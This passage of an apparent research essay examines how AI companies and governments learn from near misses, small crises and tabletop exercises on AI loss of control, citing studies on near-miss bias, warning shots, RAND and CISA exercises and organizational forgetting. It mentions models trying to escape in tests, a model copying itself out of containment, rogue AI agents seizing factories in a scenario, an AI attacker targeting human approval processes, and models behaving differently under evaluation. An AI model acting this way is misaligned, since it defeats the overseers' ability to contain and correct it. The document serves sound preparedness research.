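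The drift occurs because a learner who overrates the variable option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the mistake, while one who underrates it after an unlucky start stops choosing it and never sees the results that would have corrected the error. Denrell and March found that the same process works against new options, because people often do badly with them until they have practiced.

A simplified version shows how this could affect an organization's willingness to raise the alarm. Suppose raising the alarm has a 0.6 probability of exposing a real fault, worth +1, and a 0.4 probability of wasting time and embarrassing someone, worth −1. The average value is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the organization should keep doing it. But if it gives up after the first bad result, it will still be raising the alarm after five occasions only if all five went well, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about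 8 percent. Over the five occasions, an organization with this habit gains 0.46 on average, compared with 1 for an organization that raises the alarm every time.

More patience helps, since an organization that gave up only after a third bad result would have a 68 percent chance of still raising the alarm after five occasions. However, patience also keeps bad practices going. If raising the alarm did more harm than good, with the two probabilities reversed, the patient organization would have a 32 percent chance of still raising it after five occasions, against 1 percent for the hasty one. Denrell and March make the same point more generally, that slower learning protects poor options as well as good ones that start badly.

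Payoffs in AI safety are probably much more lopsided than this, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that 99 alarms in 100 are false and each result in a loss of 1 unit, while the remaining one prevents a loss of 1,000. Raising the alarm would then gain about 9 units per occasion on average. But an organization that gave up after the first bad result would have a 99 percent chance of stopping after its first alarm, and even a patient organization might never see the alarm that justified the others.

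Few organizations behave this mechanically, and some never leave the choice to people's memories of last time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, keeps the trials going however badly the last one went. The hot stove effect is a greater danger where raising the alarm is voluntary and the burden falls on whoever raises it. Managers may not notice when an engineer stops reporting doubts, because it looks the same as having none.

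### Rigidity under threat

The hot stove effect concerns what people do after a bad experience. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that a threat also changes how organizations behave while it lasts. People take in less information, from fewer sources, and rely on what they already believe. Control shifts to a few senior people, procedures become more formal, and the organization falls back on its most familiar responses.

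Staw and colleagues did not think rigidity was always harmful. If the threat is familiar, the best-known response is often correct, and a small group can order it quickly. It does damage when circumstances have changed so much that the old response no longer works. An AI emergency would quite possibly be such a case. For example, four executives who have always dealt with security incidents by resetting passwords and isolating a server might do the same when a model has already copied itself elsewhere, and the junior researcher who noticed the copying might not be on the call.

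Rigidity would also limit what an institution could learn from a small crisis. If only four people saw the evidence and took part in the decisions, nobody else got any practice. The organization may then permanently restrict who can make such decisions. After an engineer stops a run by mistake, for example, leaders might naturally require the research director's approval for all future stoppages. That would prevent the same mistake, but it could add an hour to the response if an emergency happened at two in the morning.

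Staw and colleagues based their theory on earlier research on individuals, groups and organizations, and did not test it in a new study. The theory is best treated as a list of things to watch for. Centralizing is also sometimes the right response, particularly in an organization where nobody knew who was in charge.

### Who learns which lesson

The reassurance and avoidance findings mostly apply to different people, so they conflict less than they may seem to. People are likely to be reassured when nobody suffered consequences and the activity is rewarding, as when a test nearly ends in disaster but the project finishes on time. People who visibly suffered consequences are likely to avoid the activity that led to them if they can stop doing it. A true near miss is harmless by definition, so it should tend to reassure, while a minor institutional crisis with embarrassment and blame should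 tend to produce avoidance.

Within one company, a near miss will often teach leaders reassurance and on-call staff avoidance. Leaders see that the outcome was fine, while the person on call remembers the lost night and the awkward meeting. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that a run need not stop, and a manager who heard only that the run had finished could easily have taken that advice as good judgment.

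The effect of avoidance also depends on what people learn to avoid. A company that becomes afraid of releasing models too early is at least more careful, though not more capable, while one whose staff become afraid of raising the alarm is worse off than before its crisis. The same event might cause either fear, and which one it causes may depend on something as minor as who had to apologize.

False reassurance is also more likely to be corrected than excessive avoidance. People who feel too safe continue the activity, so they keep getting evidence about its risks, though the evidence that corrects them may be a disaster. Those who avoid the activity get no more evidence and can overestimate the danger for years.

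### Warning shots

Writers on AI risk make a version of this argument about whole societies. They use "warning shot" to mean a smaller AI disaster, or an alarming event short of a disaster, that might persuade people to take a larger danger seriously. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known advocates of halting advanced AI development, doubt that warning shots would help much.

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case. The pandemic was an enormous warning about biological dangers, but in Soares's view governments still fell far short of what was needed to manage the risk of a worse one. Soares considers two replies. One is that AI might require something different from governments, and the other is that the response depends on the seniority of the officials giving sensible advice. Soares has some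 sympathy for the second, but wants to see it pass a more decisive test before anyone relies on it.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more detailed version of the argument. It concentrates on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more virulent in the laboratory. Experts disagreed about whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. In August 2025 the research was continuing largely without restriction, although even a small chance that a leak was responsible might have seemed enough for a ban. A ban would have affected few researchers, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the work has brought negligible benefits. They add that the subject had become more political, which may have left the world worse off than before.

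They also expect warnings about AI to be unclear, because early signs tend to appear in their least worrying form. For example, a model might first try to escape in only a small fraction of trials, in a contrived laboratory setting, and perhaps while playing a role. When a later model tries a little harder, the attempt is no longer news. This resembles near-miss bias, but in the public rather than a project team. An actual disaster might not help either, because a relatively weak AI would probably have caused it. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

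Some campaigners for a pause in AI development similarly predict that a smaller disaster would usually cause confusion. Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment caused deaths in several intensive care units. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. These campaigners think a warning only works on people who already have some idea of what it would mean.

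Some of these writers think shocks can lead to change. Yudkowsky and Soares note that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had one ready. This closely matches the finding of Wilkinson and colleagues that crises speed up the use of what already exists. The two groups disagree mainly about how much is already in place.

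Most of this argument is about political will rather than skill in making decisions. A government could decline to ban gain-of-function research and still become much faster at detecting an outbreak and distributing vaccines. It could also pass a strict law on AI and have nobody to answer emergency calls. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI company's responders would do better the second time. It is also a single case, and it was a major crisis rather than a minor one.

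Yudkowsky and Soares make one argument that bears directly on skill, which is that AI companies cannot trace failures to their causes as NASA could. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies lack this ability because they train their models instead of designing them part by part. When a model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

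If they are right, a small crisis might teach an AI company very little about its models. The company could still learn about its own response, because an ordinary investigation can find a slow alert or a confused chain of command without explaining the model's behavior. Decisions are harder when they depend on why the model did something, since responders who cannot tell a misconfigured test from a deliberate escape will be guessing, however well organized they are.

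Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warning signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in tests, as more or less a "collective shrug". OpenAI reacted more strongly in 2026 by pausing some training for two weeks, but it did so only after the Hugging Face break-in, roughly as a pessimist would have predicted.

### Whether a different account of the event helps

The most hopeful reply to the pessimists comes from the same researchers who demonstrated near-miss bias. Dillon calls a near miss resilient if people see it as a disaster that did not happen, and so as a sign that the system can cope. She calls it vulnerable if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and so as a sign that the system is in danger. People could truthfully describe the model that failed to reach an outside server because the server was down in either way. "Containment held, and no data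 left the company" makes it a resilient near miss, while "The model got out, and would have reached the server on any other day" makes it a vulnerable one.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared the two responses in scenarios about a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster avoided then made riskier choices. Information that emphasized how nearly the disaster had happened counteracted this effect, and people took more precautions. In the 2015 hurricane experiment, people also took more protective measures after hearing about a near miss with obvious damage than after hearing about a harmless one.

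In the 2015 experiment, people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who had heard nothing. Adding visible harm to the account removed that difference, but this does not mean it made people more careful than those who had heard nothing. The evidence suggests that a vulnerable account makes people about as careful as they would have been without the near miss. That is still useful to a company that has just had a lucky escape, but it falls short of the claim that near misses make institutions wiser.

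The kind of information an incident report gives may matter too. Dillon thinks near misses mostly change how bad people imagine the consequences to be, rather than how likely they think the event is. If so, a report that only gives a revised probability may have little effect. It would do better to describe what the model could have reached if the server had been running, including whose data was there and how long it would have taken anyone to notice.

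Someone has to recognize a near miss first, and leaders can make that more likely. Design World reports that Madsen's research at NASA found that staff recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency and emphasized the project's significance. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organizations using AI make near misses easy to report, protect people who raise concerns, and use reports to change tests and procedures. It also recommends treating near misses as data about the health of the whole system rather than as isolated anecdotes. A company that kept such records for a few years would also have a better idea of how often safeguards fail before something serious happens. The Bayesian calculation requires that number, which most companies would now have to guess.

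Nobody knows how well this works in a group. Dillon asks what happens when some decision-makers have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one, but leaves the question for further research. The answer could matter a great deal in an AI company, where the security team may remember that a model escaped while the board remembers that the escape did no harm.

A vivid account of danger could also make avoidance worse. Leaders might take escapes more seriously after hearing it, but staff might equally conclude that being near one is bad for a career, or executives might decide to keep every decision to themselves. After the bad week described earlier, the company would need to tell its staff that Monday's escape was a much closer call than it looked, and that the engineer who stopped Thursday's run was right to do so on the evidence available, even though the alarm was false.

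## The view that planned exercises teach what accidents cannot

In an exercise, an engineer who stops a training run because of a false alert wastes an hour of other people's time instead of two days of computation. Nobody has much reason to resent it, so the engineer is less likely to learn never to stop a run again. Exercises also offer some protection against near-miss bias. When a model fails to reach an outside server only because the server is down, the company sees one outcome and has to imagine the others. In an exercise, the organizer can repeat the scenario with the server working and show everyone what follows.

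The more common argument for exercises is that real crises arrive at random, rarely test the worst case, and do damage. The organizer of an exercise can choose the date and the people, make the scenario severe, repeat it, and stop it if something goes wrong. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky make a similar argument about government cybersecurity in *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary for the news site CyberScoop. They think checklists and response plans are not enough, and want agencies to hold realistic, military-style exercises that expose weaknesses before an attacker does. Another opinion piece, FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), points out that a completed security assessment cannot establish whether current defenses and response procedures will work together.

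Staff turnover strengthens the argument. Suppose thieves try to steal a company's model weights about once every five years, at random, and on-call engineers stay in the job for two years. The chance that an engineer is there for at least one attempt is 1 − e^(−2/5), or about 33 percent, so about two-thirds would leave without seeing one. A yearly exercise would reach all of them, usually twice.

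Real crises still have some advantages over exercises. They can happen when people are asleep, on holiday or busy, whereas people in an exercise are usually awake and expecting trouble. They also embarrass leaders, which Janis thought was the main reason executives change their procedures. Failure in a private exercise is easier to forget than failure reported in the press. Whether people who do well in exercises also do well in emergencies is a separate question, with its own evidence.

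Exercises that resemble an emergency more closely take more time and staff. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) compares several formats. In the simplest, a decision game, people get a short prompt and say what they would do. It takes an hour or two and works well online. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week, take a year to plan, and require a large staff to judge the players' moves and take notes. A company could easily hold a decision game every month, but the game would reproduce very little of the emergency. Most AI exercises so far have been tabletops, which fall between these two formats.

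Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention the best-known success of scenario planning, a related method in which managers prepare for several plausible futures. Royal Dutch Shell used it and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. The case is encouraging, but companies that planned just as carefully and did no better would not have become famous.

### Finding out whom to call

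In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 AI experts at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The experts came from the US government, foreign governments and companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes the exercise as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which is normal for such exercises.

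The main reported lesson was modest. CISA learned whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. This is still valuable, because a company that suspects on a Saturday night that its weights have been stolen should not have to start by looking for the right office. An exercise lets the company find and fix that problem before a real theft.

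CISA intended the exercise to inform a playbook on how government and industry should work together on AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* reports that a second exercise tested a draft of this playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators who were bringing AI into their systems. The agency used the first exercise to learn what the plan needed and the second to test the draft before anyone had to depend on it, a sequence that accidents rarely allow.

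Contacts are useful only while the people who made them still have the job, and the officials who learned whom to call in 2024 may not be the ones handling the next emergency. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that a new White House group on AI did not include CISA, and that experts thought this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

### Deciding whether it is an emergency

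Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France came closer to the problem that OpenAI's on-call staff faced in June 2026, when they had to judge how serious an odd alert was. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

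In their invented crisis, criminals were using FlowGPT, an advanced model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had to decide when the growing number of attacks went from a routine problem to a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Moving against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, or at least supervised it badly.

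In the second half of the exercise, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety restrictions and weights anyone could download. Any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use. A real crisis might take months to develop this way, if it ever did, but the organizers could stage it in an afternoon and make officials abandon a plan they had just agreed on.

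The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organization, ran a simulation in Washington on April 8, 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) recounts that participants played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments including China's. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

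One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. He doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all, but still thought workshops like this were a valuable starting point. The organizers concluded that existing models of crisis response might not suit the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI. That is plausible, but people who have just spent an afternoon working through several overlapping simulated catastrophes are likely to feel unprepared even if their government has prepared well.

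### Deciding what to switch off

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a loss-of-control exercise. The team ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants played the senior officials of the Principals Committee.

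At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss what to recommend to the president. The scenario then jumps forward a week. Investigators have found that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

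In all four runs, participants' preferred response depended on who was to blame. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves, for example against Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in shutting down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, since mobilizing against China would make close cooperation very difficult. Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

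They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but found they did not know which these were. They had no detailed list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, and doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. In one run, participants realized that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they needed to coordinate their response. Several of the suggestions that followed could be useful in many emergencies. These include secure communications, manual backups, and a private channel to Beijing that officials would set up in advance.

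In two runs, participants could not agree on what to tell the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Officials would do better to have this argument in a conference room in 2025 than during an actual attack, even if they don't settle it.

The results are a weaker guide to how a government would behave than the setting might suggest. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts and none had served as a principal. Former deputy secretaries took part in the series, but a finding that appeared "in all exercises" reflects what policy analysts think at least as much as what senior officials would do.

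The exercise can also be an experiment, which is a more distinctive strength. Smith and colleagues plan to run the same scenario again with some participants able to identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. Historians cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis this way. If groups with the faster analysis reach much better decisions, the government has a reason to pay for it. RAND's comparison would need many more than four runs, though, because groups differ so much.

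### Exercises with other purposes

Intelligence Rising is a much longer-running game in which countries and companies compete to develop advanced AI. Its three lead facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, averaging about four and a half hours each. Most games had 8 to 12 players, drawn from groups such as university courses, think tanks and, in four cases, AI companies. At least 39 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

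Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses two actions, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's secrets, and decides how to divide its research effort. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then works out the consequences together. The facilitators found that companies generally stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments tended to react late. Theft of model weights or other technical secrets was among the most common events.

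These patterns are hard to interpret because the same people designed the game, judged the moves and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. If a facilitator expects companies to neglect safety, for example, players may soon find that neglecting it works. The researchers also relied partly on memory and had written forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

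The game is a poor rehearsal for an urgent decision because it covers years of competition instead of a few hours. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which presented an early version, describes more suitable aims, including education and finding critical decision points. But the facilitators' own experience is relevant to emergencies. They report that after years of simulating rapid progress in AI, they were still emotionally unprepared when a real product showed such progress with little warning, though they could reason about it and change their plans fairly quickly. Practice may therefore help people think through a shock without preparing them for how it feels. This resembles Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between felt and calculated risk, although three people's recollections are thin evidence.

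Government exercises in 2026 have also served purposes other than practicing decisions. On April 27, the US Army brought 14 senior executives to the Pentagon for half a day, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, an enemy in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack the Army's networks faster than people could respond. The Army asked the executives to identify existing AI tools that could help, and hoped to try out promising ones within 30 to 90 days. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) similarly presents the event as advice on where to invest. The event was closer to planning purchases than to rehearsing for an emergency, although the general in charge of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product.

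DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that members of Congress took part in a July 2026 exercise, weighing responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Legislators would not command the response to a real attack, but they would vote on the money and legal powers it required.

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise on a similar crisis in which an AI agent played the attacker and adapted to what the defenders did. The agent moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the information behind people's decisions, and it also targeted human approval processes. Each defensive choice showed the defenders' priorities, so the agent could turn to whatever they had left less protected. CSIS wants Congress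 to encourage more games of this kind across the government. A scripted scenario is better for comparing groups because each one faces the same crisis, but an adaptive attacker is probably better at finding a weakness that the organizers had not thought of.

### Who was in the room

The exercises practiced rather different decisions.

| Exercise | When | Players | Length or format | Main decision |
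|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 2020–2024 | Usually 8–12 students, researchers or professionals | About 4.5 hours on average | How to compete and cooperate over several years |
| CISA's first AI exercise | June 2024 | More than 50 experts from government and industry | 4 hours | How to share information about an attack involving an AI system |
| Institute for Security and Technology simulation | April 2025 | Symposium participants playing US agencies and foreign governments | Workshop | How to respond to unclear signs of a loss of control |
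| Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | 50 officials and analysts over four runs | 2 hours | Whom to blame and what to shut down |
| Army exercise | April 2026 | 14 executives, with Army leaders | Half a day | Which defensive tools could help |
| European cabinet exercises | Results in July 2026 | 15–20 senior officials in each of three countries | Two turns | When attacks become a national crisis |

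In the public accounts of these exercises, nobody plays an engineer who has to decide overnight whether to stop a run. CISA's exercise probably came closest, because CISA wanted to examine companies' own response procedures, but its main concern was cooperation between organizations. In the other exercises, participants played ministers, agencies or whole companies. In a real emergency, someone much more junior would already have stopped the run or let it continue by the time a cabinet met.

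The exercises were also discussions, so a participant could say "isolate the data center" without finding out who owned it or how long isolation would take. The Robot Insurgency groups noticed that they lacked a list of what to disconnect, but they could continue the discussion without one.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (July 2025) examined situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among the companies' safety frameworks. They advised AI developers, who would make the first decisions in an incident, to write well-defined escalation protocols and hold regular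 training exercises to make sure the protocols work. They also recommended that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a model.

The report recommends that governments agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it, and that they keep better track of computing resources. It also recommends that governments consider making companies report incidents, and that they protect employees who disclose risks. Exercises would help more with some of these measures than with others. An exercise can show that a warning takes too long to reach the person who can act on it, but it cannot supply a reliable test for a model that behaves differently during evaluation.

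Speed matters because containment may fail if a model gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough by then. Measuring the minutes between a simulated warning and a decision would help more than a monthly strategy discussion, particularly if the company then tried to shorten the delay.

### What the companies have promised

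OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, its policy on severe risks from its models, provided for "safety drills". Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has provided for readiness exercises. Outsiders can tell little about a company's crisis capacity from such a commitment until they can see what the company practiced, including who took part, how long a decision took, what went wrong, and whether anything changed.

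OpenAI still holds exercises of some kind. A spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise. It is unclear from the comment whether the people on call take part, or whether anyone practices stopping a run. On July 19, the company took more than five hours to begin stopping its evaluations, so if it had already been practicing that decision, the drills had not yet made it fast. Any earlier drills may just as well have covered something else, such as a theft or a dangerous public release.

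The comment appeared in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), a report on a different type of preparation. Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen politically after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking or the internet, or even from power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. The OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios were "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

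The planning focused on educating members of Congress before such an event. Executives did not expect AI regulation to pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after the event. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar preparation to governments, but the companies would be helping to prepare the rules for their own industry.

Persuading legislators is a different skill from deciding in an emergency. An executive who can explain AI to a senator may still not know who is allowed to take a model offline. The skills overlap somewhat, since a company that has thought about public anger may warn people sooner and more clearly. But executives who have mostly rehearsed the political aftermath could spend the first hour of a real emergency thinking about blame.

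### Exercises as reassurance

The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans and drills that reassure outsiders without testing anything. An organization facing a danger it has never dealt with cannot easily know whether a plan would work, but regulators and the public still want to see one. It can satisfy them by writing a plan and then holding a drill in which the plan succeeds.

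Suppose an AI company practices a shutdown every year. The head of security, who has known the date for a month, orders a model taken offline, and an engineer confirms that it is. The company can truthfully tell a regulator that it drills for emergencies, but it has learned nothing about what would happen if the engineer could not reach the head of security or if the model had a copy elsewhere. Like a lucky escape, the drill may even leave the company worse off, because its leaders now feel prepared and the regulator has stopped asking questions.

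Clarke's objection applies most strongly to companies' promises, since a company that writes its own scenario also benefits from a good result. It fits the think tanks' exercises less well, because their participants generally came away alarmed, which would be an odd result if the exercises were designed to reassure. Huang left the Washington simulation saying there was no plan, and the Robot Insurgency groups doubted that their government could do what they were recommending.

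The think tanks' method has a different bias. Smith and colleagues asked notetakers to record which capabilities and plans the participants wanted or seemed to need. Almost any group that spends two hours simulating a war with rogue machines will want something it does not have. The method was therefore nearly certain to produce a list of gaps and could not have shown that the government was ready. The list is still useful as a checklist. For example, an agency could follow up on the participants' doubts about a large shutdown by finding out whether it can switch off even one type of machine.

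Smith and colleagues think the United States will probably develop much of its AGI policy in response to crises and specific incidents, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for officials to legislate for all of them in advance. They see games as useful for exploring a problem when people do not yet know which parts of it matter, and they do not present the exercise as proof of readiness. Future participants may also receive ready-made playbooks to criticize. This partly answers Clarke, because a plan that strangers have tried to use and criticize has at least had a chance to fail. CISA tested its draft playbook in a similar way in 2024.

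West and Gologorsky share Clarke's distrust of plans that exist only on paper, and see realistic exercises as the remedy. Such exercises work only if the organizers are willing to let them go badly. OpenAI, for instance, could test its new 30-minute rule by sending the on-call engineer an invented severe alert at two in the morning, without warning and with nothing to show that it was false. If the run was still going at half past two, the company would have found a fault that a drill staged to satisfy a regulator would probably have missed.

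## Whether the learning lasts

Small crises prepare a company for a large one only if their lessons last until it arrives, and pessimists expect the fright to wear off first. When an on-call engineer passes a surprise test at two in the morning, the result shows that the company's rule works that month. A real emergency might come three years later, after that engineer has left and someone has rewritten the rule twice. Advocates of exercises can reply that a company may hold another one, but they still need to know how often to do so.

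Several research teams have followed whole industries for years to see what happened after failures and near misses. Most counted later accidents or bankruptcies, so their results are better evidence about prevention than about how well people decide in an emergency.

### How researchers model forgetting

The standard model treats an organization's knowledge as a stock that slowly leaks away. This year's knowledge is a retained fraction of last year's, plus whatever the organization learned from new experience:

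knowledge this year = (fraction retained × knowledge last year) + new experience

If a company retains 80 percent of what it knows from one year to the next and has no new experience, it has 64 percent of the original lesson after two years and about a third (0.8⁵) after five. If it instead learns one lesson's worth every year, its total grows toward five lessons and levels off, because at five it forgets as much each year as it learns.

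Researchers can't observe an organization's stock of knowledge directly, so they infer it from performance. If recent experience predicts good results better than old experience does, they conclude that the old experience has lost some of its value. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple used a year and a half of weekly data to study learning and forgetting in 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. The cost of each pizza fell as the stores gained experience.

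Such estimates can be badly wrong. American shipyards in the Second World War were a well-known case of rapid forgetting until Thompson (2007) went back to primary records in the National Archives. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* reports much less forgetting than earlier estimates did.

Whether the learning lasts may depend more on who leaves than on how many people leave. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that the cost of building two airliners, the MD-80 and the Lockheed L-1011, rose slightly just before and after labor strikes, then soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the production line and kept the knowledge in use. An AI company might similarly get through the loss of many engineers if the people who run its incident response stay.

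### What rocket makers kept

The best-known estimate of how long lessons from failure last comes from a 2010 study by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai. They examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected its chance of failing later. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than others. After a year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

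The table extends these figures, assuming that the same fraction survives every year.

| Retained each year | Left after two years | Left after five years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (lessons from successful launches) | 12% | 0.5% | About 8 months |
| 80% (the earlier illustration) | 64% | 33% | About 3 years |
| 89% (lessons from failed launches) | 79% | 56% | About 6 years |

Desai thinks organizations learn more from failure because it makes executives search for solutions and puts them in a more open frame of mind. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example of two space shuttles. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission went well and NASA did little to investigate. Soon afterwards, the same fault destroyed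 Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

This is good news about failures but not about near misses. The launch study found that organizations were poor at learning from near misses and small failures, and Madsen and Desai also found that the size of a failure affected how well organizations learned from it. A lost rocket is expensive and public, but most organizations recover from it, so it is closer to a minor institutional crisis than to the model that fails to escape only because a server is down.

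### Doubts about the rocket figures

The usual method for measuring learning from failure, which these results rely on, can show learning where none occurred. It predicts each outcome from an organization's running totals of past successes and failures. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied it to 1,000 randomly generated outcomes, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. No learning could have taken place, yet the results showed statistically significant learning from failure. When they repeated the test many times, such false results appeared about half the time, instead of the 5 percent that researchers normally accept.

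One reason is that after an organization's first failed launch, each success adds to its total of past successes, so the total is highest at the launch that fails next. The same is true between the second and third failures. Among launches with the same number of past failures, the one that fails therefore always has the most past successes, even if outcomes are random. Under the method, this pattern counts as evidence that success makes organizations careless, and the estimates then tend to show past failures making them safer.

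Bennett and Snyder went on to study 111,719 liver transplants in the United States. The usual method again showed apparent learning, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it produced from random data. They then used a method that avoids the problem by looking only at recent outcomes. When a center's previous transplant patient had died within a day of the operation, the next patient's risk of dying that quickly was, if anything, higher, by about 0.7 percentage points from a base of about 1 percent.

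Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted the launch study, and they accept that its controls may have reduced the problem. Their method covers at most the previous ten operations, so it would miss a lesson that took a hospital a year to put into practice. But Madsen and Desai got the figures of 89 and 34 percent by adding a measure of forgetting to a model of the disputed kind. Lessons from failures plausibly last longer than lessons from successes, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

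The industry's overall record is also less impressive than an 89 percent retention rate might suggest. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate of orbital launches above 5 percent, with no significant improvement in fifty years. Both findings could be true, because one organization can retain a lesson for years while new companies and new rockets keep entering the industry without it. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it succeeded, and The Space Review notes that some of the causes resembled those of failures in rockets that first flew decades earlier.

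### Which near misses airlines learned from

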